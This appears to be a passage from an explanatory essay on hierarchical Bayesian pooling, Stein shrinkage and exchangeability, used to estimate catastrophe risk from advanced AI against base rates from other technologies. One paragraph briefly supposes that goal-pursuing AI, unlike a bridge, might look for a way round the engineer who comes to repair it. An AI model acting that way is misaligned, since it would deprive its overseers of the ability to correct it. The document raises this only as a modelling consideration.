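| 4 | 0.82 | 6.7% | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 9.1% | 0.47 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.8% | 0.82 | 6.7% |

A forecaster who assumes the smaller spread needs data from 100 AI systems to reach the estimate that the other forecaster reaches with four. Longer records for the same four systems wouldn't close the gap. Even perfect measurement would raise the weights only to 0.90 and 0.26, because four systems may still not be typical of their class.

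Actuaries set insurance premiums this way, a practice Morris traces to 1918, and call the weight on a group's own claims its *credibility*. Lecture slides from Duke University apply the same method to pupils' test scores. In their example, scores vary within a classroom with a standard deviation of 9.21, and classroom averages vary with a standard deviation of 4.97. The overall average therefore counts as much as about 3.4 pupils' scores. A classroom with four pupils gets a weight of 0.54 on its own scores, and one with thirty gets 0.90.

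In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) illustrated the role of sample size with a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. They reran their model after cutting one site's sample from 138 children to 30, and again after raising it to 300. The less certain a site's own result is, the more the model pulls it towards the other sites' results.

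### What counts as a large spread

A standard deviation in log-odds, such as ω, is hard for most people to interpret, but it can be converted into a ratio of odds. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, suggest picking two groups at random and calculating how much their odds would typically differ. The median ratio of the larger odds to the smaller is 1.3 for ω = 0.3, 2.6 for ω = 1 and 4.2 for ω = 1.5.

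If the broad mean is 1%, 95% of classes fall between 0.6% and 1.8% when ω is 0.3, and between 0.05% and 16% when ω is 1.5. Choosing 0.3 means assuming that bicycles, payment networks and AI systems all have accident rates within a factor of two of the average, which seems hard to believe.

A spread of 1.5 would be very large in medical statistics. Röver and colleagues cite a scale on which 0.1 to 0.5 is "reasonable", 0.5 to 1 is "fairly high" and anything above 1 is "fairly extreme". That scale describes how much a treatment's effect differs between trials, which usually test similar treatments on similar patients. Technologies within a class vary much more, so the medical figures are probably too low for them.

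### A new system with no record

So far the estimate describes the average AI system in the class, but the forecaster wants the risk from a new one. If the new system had its own record, the model would weigh that record against the class average in the same way, giving the record a weight of τ²/(τ² + *s*²), which is one half when τ and *s* are both 1. With no record, the weight is zero and the class average is the central estimate.

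The new system is still harder to predict than the average. Its true rate may differ from the class average, which adds a variance of τ², and the class average is itself uncertain. The variance of that average is (1 − *w*)ω², so the total variance for the new system is

τ² + (1 − *w*)ω².

This is 1.41 when ω is 1.5 and 1.08 when ω is 0.3. Together with the central estimate, it defines the *predictive distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible rate for the new system.

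| | ω = 1.5 | ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the four AI systems | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Central estimate | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 95% range for the new system | 0.7% to 42% | 0.2% to 10% |
| Mean probability | 10.5% | 2.3% |

The mean probability is higher than the central estimate in both columns because the predictive distribution is symmetrical in log-odds but not in probabilities. When ω is 1.5, an error of two standard deviations downwards lowers the rate by six percentage points, from 6.7% to 0.7%, while the same error upwards raises it by 37 points.

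Deciding whether to build or release the system requires the mean. Suppose its yearly accident rate is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. The chance of an accident next year is half of 1% plus half of 25%, which is 13%. The midpoint in log-odds is about 5.5%, but someone who bets against an accident at those odds should expect to lose money.

*Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (Clarkson, Bull and colleagues, 2024) uses a hierarchical model of wear in seven machine tools to decide when to inspect each one, based on expected value. Sharing data between the tools lowered the expected cost compared with modelling them separately. However, the tools were nominally identical, which made the case for pooling unusually strong.

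Decisions about several new systems require the whole predictive distribution, not just its mean. The systems share an uncertain class average, so they would tend to be safe or dangerous together, which affects the chance that at least one fails.

Raising the estimate from the centre to the mean counts the high-risk technologies twice if the starting figure is already a mean. Base rates usually are means, because they come from counting. The 1% in this example is a median, so half of all technologies have a higher rate and half have a lower one. If ω is 1.5 and τ is 1, a median rate of 1% corresponds to a mean rate of about 3.6% across all technologies, and a counted frequency of 1% corresponds to a median rate of only 0.2%.

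### Estimating the between-class spread

The observed averages of different classes vary because their true averages differ and because the measurements are noisy. If the variance of the noise is known, the simplest way to estimate ω² is to subtract it from the variance of the observed averages.

This works well with many groups. Hull and Kolesár estimated how much different schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, raised test scores. Their estimates for 172 combinations of elementary school and grade had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. As a rough calculation, the square root of 0.121² − 0.052² gives a true standard deviation of about 0.11, so most of the differences in the data were real.

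With only a few groups, the observed variance can be far from the true variance by chance. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact averages of some classes of technology, and the observed standard deviation among those averages is 1. The table shows the standard 95% confidence interval for ω and what each end would mean for the four AI systems.

| Classes with known averages | 95% interval for ω | Weight on the AI systems | Central estimate |
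|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 0.35 to 0.99 | 2.3% to 9.7% |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 0.47 to 0.89 | 3.0% to 7.9% |
| 172 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 4.3% to 5.3% |

Data from only three classes are compatible with almost any weight. Adding more AI systems doesn't help much, because it improves the estimate for one class without showing how much classes differ. The forecaster needs more classes, but people would seriously compare only a limited number of kinds of technology with AI.

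The table is also optimistic because it leaves out the measurement error in real class averages. The variance between classes is estimated by subtracting the variance due to this error from the observed variance. If the result is negative, which a true variance cannot be, the estimate is usually set to zero.

One unusual class can also change the result for all the others. Röver, Rindskopf and Friede reanalysed trials of aspirin for preventing a second heart attack, one of which suggested harm while the rest suggested a benefit. Including that trial roughly doubled the estimated spread, from 0.09 to 0.20, which reduced the pooling for every trial. Similarly, adding nuclear weapons to a list of technologies could raise the weight on AI's own record, even though it provides no new information about AI.

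### Eight schools

The standard example of this problem comes from Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981). Eight American high schools ran randomised experiments to test whether coaching raised scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test. Each school corresponds to a reference class, and the question is how much the true effect of coaching varied between schools.

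| School | Measured effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28.4 | 14.9 |
| B | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| C | −2.8 | 16.3 |
| D | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| E | −0.6 | 9.4 |
| F | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| G | 18.0 | 10.4 |
| H | 12.2 | 17.6 |

The eight measured effects of coaching have a variance of about 111, while noise would produce a variance of about 169 even if coaching worked equally well at every school. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a negative number, so the spread of the true effects is estimated as zero. The software package described in *ebnm* (2021) reaches the same result by *empirical Bayes*, a method that estimates the spread from the data and then treats the estimate as exact. It therefore pools the schools completely, giving schools A and C the same estimate even though coaching looks far better at A.

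Few people would conclude that coaching was equally effective in every school, even though zero is the single most likely value of the spread in its effects. Röver, Rindskopf and Friede calculated a probability for each possible spread, starting from a *flat prior*, which treats every value as equally likely before the data are considered. The median spread was 5.2 points, with a 95% range from 0 to 17.3.

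School A's estimated effect depends heavily on where the spread falls in that range. With a spread of zero, the estimate is 7.9 points, the same as every other school's. The weighting formula gives about 10 points at the median spread and about 20 at the top of the range. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives 10.5. A forecaster who reports only 7.9 or 10.5 hides this dependence on an unknown spread.

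The true effects might well vary little between the schools, because they ran similar programmes to prepare pupils for the same test. Classes of technology have less in common, and there is far less data on how often they cause catastrophes.

### How much the prior matters

When the data leave the spread uncertain, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) compared several priors on the eight-schools data, all intended to have little influence. With the flat prior, a wide range of spreads remained plausible, mostly below 20 points. A prior from the *inverse-gamma* family, then popular because it simplified the calculations, put most of its probability on spreads between 0.5 and 5 points. The data were too weak to change this, so the final distribution closely followed the prior and the model pooled the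 schools more strongly.

Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The flat prior left a long tail of unrealistically large spreads, which would have led to too little pooling. A *half-Cauchy* prior, which is highest at zero and falls away slowly, removed much of the tail. With one or two groups, the flat prior in effect gives an infinite spread, so there is no pooling at all. Gelman recommended a flat prior in general, but a more informative one when there are fewer than about five groups.

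The same thing happens in the AI example. If the forecaster has no other classes with known averages, the only evidence about ω is the gap between the AI systems' 10% and the broad mean of 1%. The table compares the flat prior with three *half-normal* priors. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it makes small spreads more likely than large ones. Its scale controls how quickly it falls.

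| Prior on ω | ω is 95% likely to be below | Average weight on the AI systems | Mean probability for a new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 2.2% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 5.8% |
| Half-normal, scale 1.0 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 9.2% |
| Flat | No limit | 1.00 | 14.9% |

The highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest, although all four use the same data. Both middle rows are reasonable choices. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends a scale of 0.5 for many medical applications, and 1.0 if very large differences between trials are possible. The estimate is 5.8% with one of these scales and 9.2% with the other.

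Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued for the half-Cauchy as a default prior. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 instead.

The half-normal and half-Cauchy priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to very large spreads. Röver, Bender and colleagues compared versions that both have a median of 1. The half-normal gives a 5% chance to spreads above 2.9, while the half-Cauchy gives the same chance to spreads above 12.7. A spread of 12.7 in log-odds is absurd for medical trials. It is less obviously absurd for the risk of human extinction from different technologies, since that risk is practically zero for zip fasteners but not for engineered viruses.

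*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) still recommends inverse-gamma priors when there are few groups, provided that the researcher centres the prior on a plausible spread from earlier work. Gelman objected mainly to the versions that researchers use because they have no such information, so the two positions disagree less than they seem to. Röver, Bender and colleagues add that a prior's effect in practice depends on which range of spreads gets most of the probability, and that small differences in its shape rarely matter much.

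### Where a prior could come from

One way to set ω is to ask people. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) suggests asking a researcher for the largest difference they would expect between two comparable studies. A forecaster could answer the same question about technologies. If they expect the odds for two classes to differ by more than a factor of ten only 5% of the time, ω is about 0.83, the weight on the four AI systems is 0.58, and the central estimate is 3.9%. Changing the factor to a hundred doubles ω to 1.66 and raises the estimate to 7.1%.

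This approach is useful because it turns a vague argument about whether AI is "just another technology" into a disagreement about a number. But the people who answer may already have an opinion about AI risk and choose the number that supports it. Asking about other technologies before anyone mentions AI helps reduce this bias.

Another option is to measure the spread in other data. *The Quantification of Replicability* describes a prior built from many other pairs of studies, since a single pair can't show how much such pairs usually differ. In *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk*, Haines, Goold and Shoun (2025) similarly use past data from the whole industry to set the priors for insurance programmes too new to have much history.

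For AI, the forecaster could collect rates of ordinary accidents in many classes of technology, such as aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, and calculate how much they vary. These rates are available and would at least rule out some values of ω. But they are a weak guide to how much rates of catastrophe vary, because two technologies might injure people at similar rates even though only one of them could kill millions. The spread for catastrophes would then be much larger.

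A forecaster can also reduce the spread between classes by adding a characteristic to the model that explains part of it. Röver, Rindskopf and Friede discuss nine studies of nitrogen dioxide and respiratory illness in children, some of which had adjusted their results for the children's sex. Once the model allowed for this difference, the median spread fell from 0.065 to 0.025, and each study's estimate moved towards the average for its own type. A model of technologies could similarly pull AI towards the rate expected for technologies that act autonomously or spread quickly, instead of the rate for all technologies. But each added characteristic uses up some of the data, so a model with three to eight classes can include one at most.

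Whatever the source of the prior, the forecaster should show the estimate under several spreads. Röver, Rindskopf and Friede recommend a *trace plot*, which draws each estimate as a curve against the spread and shows underneath how plausible each spread is. The choice of prior hardly matters if the curve is nearly flat over the plausible range, but in the AI example the curve is steep.

### Adding a third level

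The model applies the same formula at each level when AI systems are nested within digital technologies, which are nested within all technologies. Its average for digital technologies falls between their own record and the mean for all technologies. The model then uses that average as the broad mean for AI systems.

If no AI system has a usable record, AI's own data gets zero weight and the digital class gets all the weight. Suppose a typical technology has a rate of 1%, digital technologies have a measured rate of 4%, and the weight on the digital record is 0.8. The central estimate is then 3.0% for both digital technologies and a new AI system. If the digital class had no usable record either, the estimate would fall back to 1%.

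The uncertainty grows as the weight passes up. Let ψ be the spread of classes such as digital technologies around the mean for all technologies, and *w* the weight on the digital record. The variance for a new AI system is then

τ² + ω² + (1 − *w*)ψ².

Without AI records to reduce the uncertainty about the class, all of ω² remains in the variance, rather than only part of it. If τ and ψ are both 1, the mean probability for a new AI system is 5.1% when ω is 0.3 and 8.8% when ω is 1.5, although the central estimate is 3.0% in both cases.

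This increase depends on treating 3.0% as the rate for a typical digital technology. If 3.0% were instead a counted frequency across digital technologies, the mean for a new AI system would be 3.0% under either spread, provided that AI is no more likely than other digital technologies to be at the dangerous end. A larger ω would then make the forecaster less certain about the system's true rate, but it wouldn't change the probability to use today.

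## What shrinkage theorems guarantee for a single case

A hierarchical model moves the estimate for AI towards the average of a wider class because it assumes that the members of that class are somewhat alike. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that shrinking estimates of three or more noisily measured quantities can lower their expected total error, even if the quantities are unrelated. This result doesn't justify pulling AI's risk towards the rate for all technologies, because it concerns the total error over a set of measured quantities, and the forecaster wants to estimate a single quantity that nobody has measured.

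### Stein's result and the James–Stein formula

Suppose we measure each of *n* unknown quantities once, with independent, normally distributed noise and a standard error of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which means no pooling. The squared errors of these estimates add up to *n* on average.

For one or two quantities, the obvious estimate is *admissible*, which means that no other method does at least as well for all possible true values and better for some of them. Stein proved that the obvious estimate is not admissible for three or more quantities.

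In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published a simple formula that beats it. They multiply every measurement *x*ᵢ by the same factor,

1 − (*n* − 2)/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are 3, −1 and 2, *S* is 14 and the factor is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The estimates are then 2.79, −0.93 and 1.86. With only two quantities, *n* − 2 is zero and the formula leaves the measurements alone.

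The formula works because noise spreads measurements out. If the squares of ten true values add up to 50, the squares of their measurements add up to 60 on average, since the noise in each measurement adds 1. Pulling the measurements inwards corrects for some of this excess.

Nothing is special about zero as the point to shrink towards. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, note that any fixed set of target values will do. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the average of the measurements, *x̄*, as the target. Their estimate of each quantity is

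*x̄* + [1 − (*n* − 3)/*V*](*x*ᵢ − *x̄*),

where *V* is the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from *x̄*. This version needs at least four quantities, because the data also have to supply the average.

This is partial pooling, with (*n* − 3)/*V* as the weight on the broad mean. The hierarchical model justified such a weight by assuming that the true values come from a normal distribution. The theorem does not need that assumption. It guarantees that the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The expectation is an average over many repetitions of the measurements, so shrinking can still do worse on any one set of data.

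The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size. With 18 quantities and fixed targets, the raw measurements have an expected total error of 18. The James–Stein formula reduces this to 2 if every true value equals its target. If the true values are typically one standard error from their targets, the expected total is at most 10.5, and if they are ten standard errors away, it is about 17.9. An irrelevant target therefore doesn't increase the expected total error, but it barely reduces it.

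The target does have to be reasonably stable. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) describes ways of choosing a target that make shrinkage worse than using the raw measurements. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that this can happen when the target changes a lot from one set of data to the next. A forecaster who looks at AI's record first and then picks a broad class to fit it runs a similar risk.

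### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the method on batting averages, the share of a player's attempts (at-bats) that produce a hit. They took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages over the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because an extreme case should be hard for the method.

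They converted the averages to a scale on which each had a standard error of about 1. The formula gave a weight of 0.209 to each player's own record and 0.791 to the group average. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages, close to the 18 that noise alone would produce, and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinking improved the forecast for 15 of the 18 players.

The players differed so little in ability that ignoring their individual records would also have worked well. Pericchi and Perez (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* and found that forecasting the group average of 0.265 for everyone gave a mean squared error only 13% higher than Efron and Morris's method, while using the raw averages gave an error 250% higher than that method.

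Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover batting averages, because 45 at-bats can only produce a whole number of hits from 0 to 45. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* shows that the guarantee fails when the data can take only finitely many values. For example, if half the players always got a hit and the other half never did, the raw averages would be exactly right, and shrinking them would only add error. Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes the effect as "quite insensitive" to the exact probability model, which is reasonable for real players.

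The guarantee is less reassuring for catastrophes. The number of disasters among a fixed number of technologies is also a whole number, and many of the true rates may be zero or very close to it. For a technology that can't cause a catastrophe, the raw estimate of zero is correct.

### Foreign cars in Chicago

In Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), Efron and Morris added an unrelated quantity to the baseball problem, the share of cars in Chicago that are foreign. Vassend and colleagues use this example to show how little the theorem depends on the quantities being related. Shrinking all 19 estimates towards their common average lowers the expected total error, even though nobody thinks Chicago's cars affect hitting.

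The result also depends on how the analyst codes the data. Suppose 40% of the sampled cars are foreign and 60% are domestic. The average of the 19 figures is about 27% if the analyst enters the foreign share, and only slightly higher if the analyst enters the domestic share. Shrinking toward the average therefore lowers whichever share the analyst enters, even though the two shares must add up to 100%.

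A calculation with Efron and Morris's formula shows how large the difference can be. It assumes a sample of 45 cars, 18 of them foreign, so that the proportion of foreign cars is as noisy as a batting average.

| Quantity added to the 18 players | Estimated share of foreign cars | Forecast for Clemente |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.290 |
| Foreign cars, 40% | 31% | 0.306 |
| Domestic cars, 60% | 53% | 0.350 |

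The two codings of the same sample give very different estimates for the cars and also change the forecast for Clemente. His average for the rest of the season was 0.346, so the bottom row is the best forecast of him, but only by accident. The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error under either coding and doesn't show which one to prefer.

When all the quantities are of the same kind, the natural solution is to code them the same way. Swapping every success rate for a failure rate then makes no difference if the shrinkage target is the group average. So a forecaster who uses the rate of catastrophe per year for every technology avoids this problem. But there is no natural common coding for the share of species that died out, the share of resources that corporations control and the risk per invention, so if a forecaster combines these, the choice of units will affect the answer.

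### Lower total error, higher error for one case

The theorem allows the estimate for one quantity to get much worse as long as the estimates for the others improve enough to make up for it. Stein pointed out that if only one quantity matters, the presence of other unknown ones "cannot make our task any easier". He also worked out roughly how much worse the estimate for a single quantity can get.

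If 99 of 100 technologies have true values exactly at the target and the other is ten standard errors away, the raw measurements have an expected squared error of 1 each, or 100 in total. Shrinking them toward the target cuts the total to about 50, by Stein's approximation. But about half of that comes from the unusual technology, whose expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is the unusual one would do much better without shrinkage.

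Efron's chapter gives a milder example, a simulation with ten quantities in which nine had true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth was 4. Shrinking reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine of the others, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Vassend and colleagues illustrate the choice with two imaginary statisticians who have the same data on the same three problems. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the lowest total error and shrinks her estimates. Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each problem for its own sake and uses the raw measurements. Someone deciding how to regulate advanced AI is in Mr. One-at-a-Timer's position, because better estimates of the risk from bicycles and payment networks don't make up for a bad estimate of the risk from AI.

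One reply is to give the error for AI more weight while keeping the other errors in the total. Vassend and colleagues note that the theorem still holds under many unequal weightings. But as the weight on AI grows, the problem gets closer to estimating a single quantity, for which the raw measurement is admissible. Stein also warned that shrinkage may bring little or no improvement for someone who wants to minimise the largest error instead of the total.

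None of this means that other cases are useless for estimating one. If the true values are close enough together, shrinking can improve every estimate in the group. Vassend and colleagues give the example of average heights in northern European countries, which people already have reason to think are similar. "Close enough" has a fairly exact meaning. If the group average gets a fixed weight of *B*, the expected squared error for one quantity falls only if its true value is within

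√[(2 − *B*)/*B*]

standard errors of the group average. With the baseball weight of 0.791, the limit is 1.24 standard errors, or about 0.08 in batting average.

A forecaster needs some reason to think that AI's true rate is near the wider class's average before using that class to improve the estimate for AI. Stein's theorem doesn't provide one, because it holds whether or not the quantities being estimated are close to each other. Vassend and colleagues add that people who treat probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief have no grounds for combining problems they consider completely unrelated, even if they want the lowest total error.

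Stein advised splitting very large groups into parts and shrinking within each part separately, which does better if the parts differ appreciably. But the theorem doesn't determine where to split, and the choice can matter even with thousands of cases. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, describes a brain-scan study that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. Testing all the locations together flagged 198 as different. When Efron tested the front and back halves of the brain separately, the same method flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Efron had no scientific reason for dividing the brain there, and left open which analysis was correct.

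### The Clemente problem

After 45 at-bats, Clemente had the highest average of the 18 players, 0.400. Efron and Morris's formula pulled it down to 0.290, and he then hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. Efron calls the difficulty of protecting unusual cases like this one the "Clemente problem". Baseball fans already knew Clemente was an exceptional hitter, but the formula lowered his average as if he were an ordinary player who had been lucky.

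The raw average of 0.400 was 0.054 too high and the shrunken forecast was 0.056 too low, so the two were almost equally accurate. That fits the limit of 0.08 on either side of the group average, since Clemente's later result was 0.081 above that average. Shrinking would have made the forecast worse by a larger margin for a player further from the average.

Thurman Munson's record shows why the formula shrinks extreme averages so heavily. Munson, another star, started the season with an average of 0.178 and then hit 0.316, so the shrunken forecast of about 0.245 was far better than the raw one. Clemente's early average was only about two standard errors above the group's, and the best of 18 equally good players would quite often do that well by luck. Fans had reason from earlier seasons to trust Clemente's record more than Munson's, but nothing in the 45 at-bats showed this.

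### Limiting the shrinkage

One solution is a *limited translation estimator*, which uses the James–Stein estimate but caps its distance from the raw measurement at a chosen number of standard errors. With a cap of one standard error (about 0.066 in the baseball data), the forecast for Clemente is 0.400 − 0.066 = 0.334. According to Efron's chapter, this cap loses only about 10% of the overall advantage of shrinking.

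Efron and Morris also tried a tighter cap of 0.68 standard errors, which raised the forecast for Clemente to 0.351. It cut the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the savings. But the actual total error for the 18 players rose from 5.01 to about 5.8, and the forecast for Munson got worse. Any cap that keeps the forecasts for truly exceptional players close to their records does the same for players who were merely lucky or unlucky.

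Another solution is to change the prior. The formula moves every player the same fraction of the way to the average because it implicitly assumes that true abilities are normally distributed, with extreme values very rare. Assuming a larger spread would reduce the shrinkage for everyone, including the ordinary players who benefit from it. A *heavy-tailed* prior gives more probability to extreme values but leaves the middle of the distribution much the same.

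Pericchi and Perez compared the normal prior with two heavy-tailed ones, scaling all three to put the middle half of the players in the same range. Under a *double exponential* prior, the pull towards the average grows with distance at first and then levels off, much as it does with limited translation. Under a *Cauchy* prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull eventually fades, so the group average has almost no effect on the estimate for a record far enough from it.

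| Method | Forecast for Clemente | Forecast for Munson | Mean squared error, relative to the normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record only | 0.400 | 0.178 | 350% |
| Group average only | 0.265 | 0.265 | 113% |
| Normal prior | 0.290 | 0.245 | 100% |
| Double exponential prior | 0.304 | 0.237 | 99% |
| Cauchy prior | 0.314 | 0.238 | 95% |
| Result for the rest of the season | 0.346 | 0.316 | |

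These versions estimate the group's average and spread from the data and then treat them as exact. When Pericchi and Perez also modelled the uncertainty in both, the two Cauchy models had errors about 7% lower than those of the normal prior in the table. Only the three Cauchy models gave 80% prediction intervals that included Clemente's 0.346.

The 7% reduction in mean squared error lowers the typical error only from about 0.035 to 0.033, on one set of 18 players that statisticians have studied for half a century. Two standard measures of predictive fit slightly favoured the normal priors. The better reason to use heavy tails is that they let the estimate follow a strong record when it conflicts with the group average. That would be useful when estimating the risk from an AI system with a long and alarming record of accidents.

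### A case with no observations

Stein's theorem compares two ways of estimating measured quantities. An AI system that nobody has built has no measurement to shrink, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it, however many other technologies are in the data. A hierarchical model does give a forecast for the new system, but only by assuming that it is comparable with the old ones.

Heavy tails don't change this, because their effect depends on a conflict between a case's own record and the group average. Suppose the median accident rate across technologies is 1% a year and, under a normal prior, the log-odds of their rates have a standard deviation of 1. One AI system has had two accidents in four years, which gives a measured rate of 50% with a standard error of 1 in log-odds. Another has no record at all. The table uses the same three priors as before, again matched so that the middle half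 of technologies falls in the same range.

| Prior | Central estimate with two accidents in four years | Central estimate with no record | 95% range with no record | Mean probability with no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 1% | 0.14% to 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Double exponential | 26% | 1% | 0.05% to 16% | 2.5% |
| Cauchy | 38% | 1% | 0.0002% to 98% | 6.3% |

For the system with a record, the central estimate rises from 9% to 38% as the prior's tails get heavier, because heavier tails make it more plausible that the system really is unusual. For the system without a record, the central estimate is 1% under every prior, because there are no data to pull it away from the group average. Heavier tails only widen the predictive distribution around that estimate.

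The wider distribution does raise the mean probability in this example, from 1.6% to 6.3%. The increase comes from the Cauchy prior the forecaster chose at the start, not from any observation of AI. That prior gives a nearly 5% chance that a technology picked at random has an accident rate above 50% a year. As in the earlier examples, the mean would not rise if the 1% were a counted frequency instead of a median.

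Someone who thinks advanced AI is an outlier among technologies, as Clemente was among hitters, therefore can't rely on the model to detect it. Fans could point to Clemente's earlier seasons, and a forecaster needs similar evidence from outside the list of base rates. One source is a known characteristic that predicts the outcome. Efron gives the example of a 55-year-old who wants to donate a kidney but can't practically take the long series of tests that measures kidney function. Among 157 healthy volunteers who took the tests, scores fell with age. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while the line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age, and Efron says most statisticians would prefer −1.46 as the estimate for the donor. Knowing the donor's age moves the estimate away from the overall average without any test of the donor's kidneys. But the volunteers included people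 younger and older than 55, whereas no existing AI system is as capable as the one whose risk the forecaster wants to estimate, so a forecaster who used capability as the predictor would have to extrapolate.

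## Deciding whether AI is comparable with earlier cases

All the methods so far assume that the new case is similar enough to the old ones for a forecaster to learn from them. The exact form of this assumption is called *exchangeability*. A forecaster who doubts it for advanced AI can add the suspected difference to the model, give the earlier cases less weight, or allow some probability that AI needs a separate estimate. Each option still requires a judgement about how similar AI is to the earlier cases, and people who have argued about this for years still disagree.

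### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if, given what the forecaster knows, swapping their labels would not change any probability. Suppose two of five technologies, A to E, will cause accidents. A forecaster who considers the five exchangeable thinks A and B are as likely to be those two as D and E.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who developed the idea, proved that this modest judgement has a large consequence. If the forecaster would consider any number of such cases exchangeable, the forecaster's probabilities must be the same as if all the cases shared one unknown rate, θ. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* cases with *k* accidents is then

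∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(θ) dθ,

where π(θ) is the forecaster's prior for the rate. Old cases provide evidence about θ, and θ determines the forecast for the next case. With a long record, that forecast is simply the observed frequency, so exchangeability is what justifies a direct inference.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not the process that produced the cases. Cases can be exchangeable without being alike. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to pooling schools because records showed they "differ widely". A post on Gelman's blog, *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), replies that Kempthorne confused exchangeable with identical. Schools can differ a great deal and still be exchangeable to someone who has no idea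 which ones are better.

A commenter on the post points out that, under exchangeability, the order of the cases can't matter. The forecast must be the same after twelve accidents scattered among 24 cases as after three safe cases, twelve accidents in a row and nine more safe cases. This assumption fits AI poorly because its makers change it with every release.

Hierarchical models assume exchangeability twice, once for the cases within each class and once for the classes themselves. De Finetti explained the difference with two coins. If they look exactly alike, all the tosses are exchangeable. If they have nothing in common, tosses of one are no evidence about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one provide some evidence about the other, but less directly than the other's own tosses. For a type of coin that nobody has tossed, all the evidence is indirect. Someone forecasting the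 risk from an AI system more capable than any yet built also has only indirect evidence.

Lindley and Novick (1979) complain in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* that standard statistical procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore the new case. A thousand technologies might be exchangeable with each other while the next one isn't exchangeable with them. The new case can also be comparable in only one respect. In their example, 40% of the patients who tested positive for a disease had it. That figure applies to a new patient from the same population, but if the patient comes from a city where the disease is rarer, a positive result is less likely to mean disease, even though the test may be just as reliable.

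### When AI has a known difference

Cases are no longer simply exchangeable once the forecaster knows of a difference between them that bears on the outcome. Fortini and Petrone give the example of a cancer treatment that several hospitals are testing. If all the hospitals use the same dose, their names carry no information and the hospitals are exchangeable. If the doses differ, a forecaster should expect similar results from hospitals with similar doses. The model can account for this by including dose as a predictor, and the differences between hospitals that dose doesn't explain may again be exchangeable.

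Many people think the relevant difference for AI is that it can pursue goals. A bridge may collapse, but it doesn't look for a way round the engineer who comes to repair it. A simple model would be

log-odds of an accident = α + β*z*,

where *z* is 1 for technologies that pursue goals and 0 for the rest. If the class contains both kinds, the data provide an estimate of β. If every past technology has *z* = 0, they provide none, and the forecaster's final view of β is whatever it was at the start. Suppose the other technologies have an accident rate of 1%. The estimate for AI is still 1% if goals make no difference, 4.8% if they multiply the odds by 5, and 20% if they multiply them by 25. A million more bicycles would not help to choose between these.

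Some past technologies, such as autopilots, trading programs and computer worms, do pursue goals in a limited way. Including them makes it possible to estimate β, but only for narrow goals and modest abilities, so applying the estimate to far more capable systems is again an extrapolation.

Such a comparison can mislead for another reason. Lindley and Novick use an example with 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

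| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

A medical treatment can look helpful across all patients but harmful when men and women are considered separately. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can occur when most of the treated patients are men and men recover more often with or without the treatment. Goal-pursuing technologies could look safe for a similar reason if people have mostly installed them where little can go wrong.

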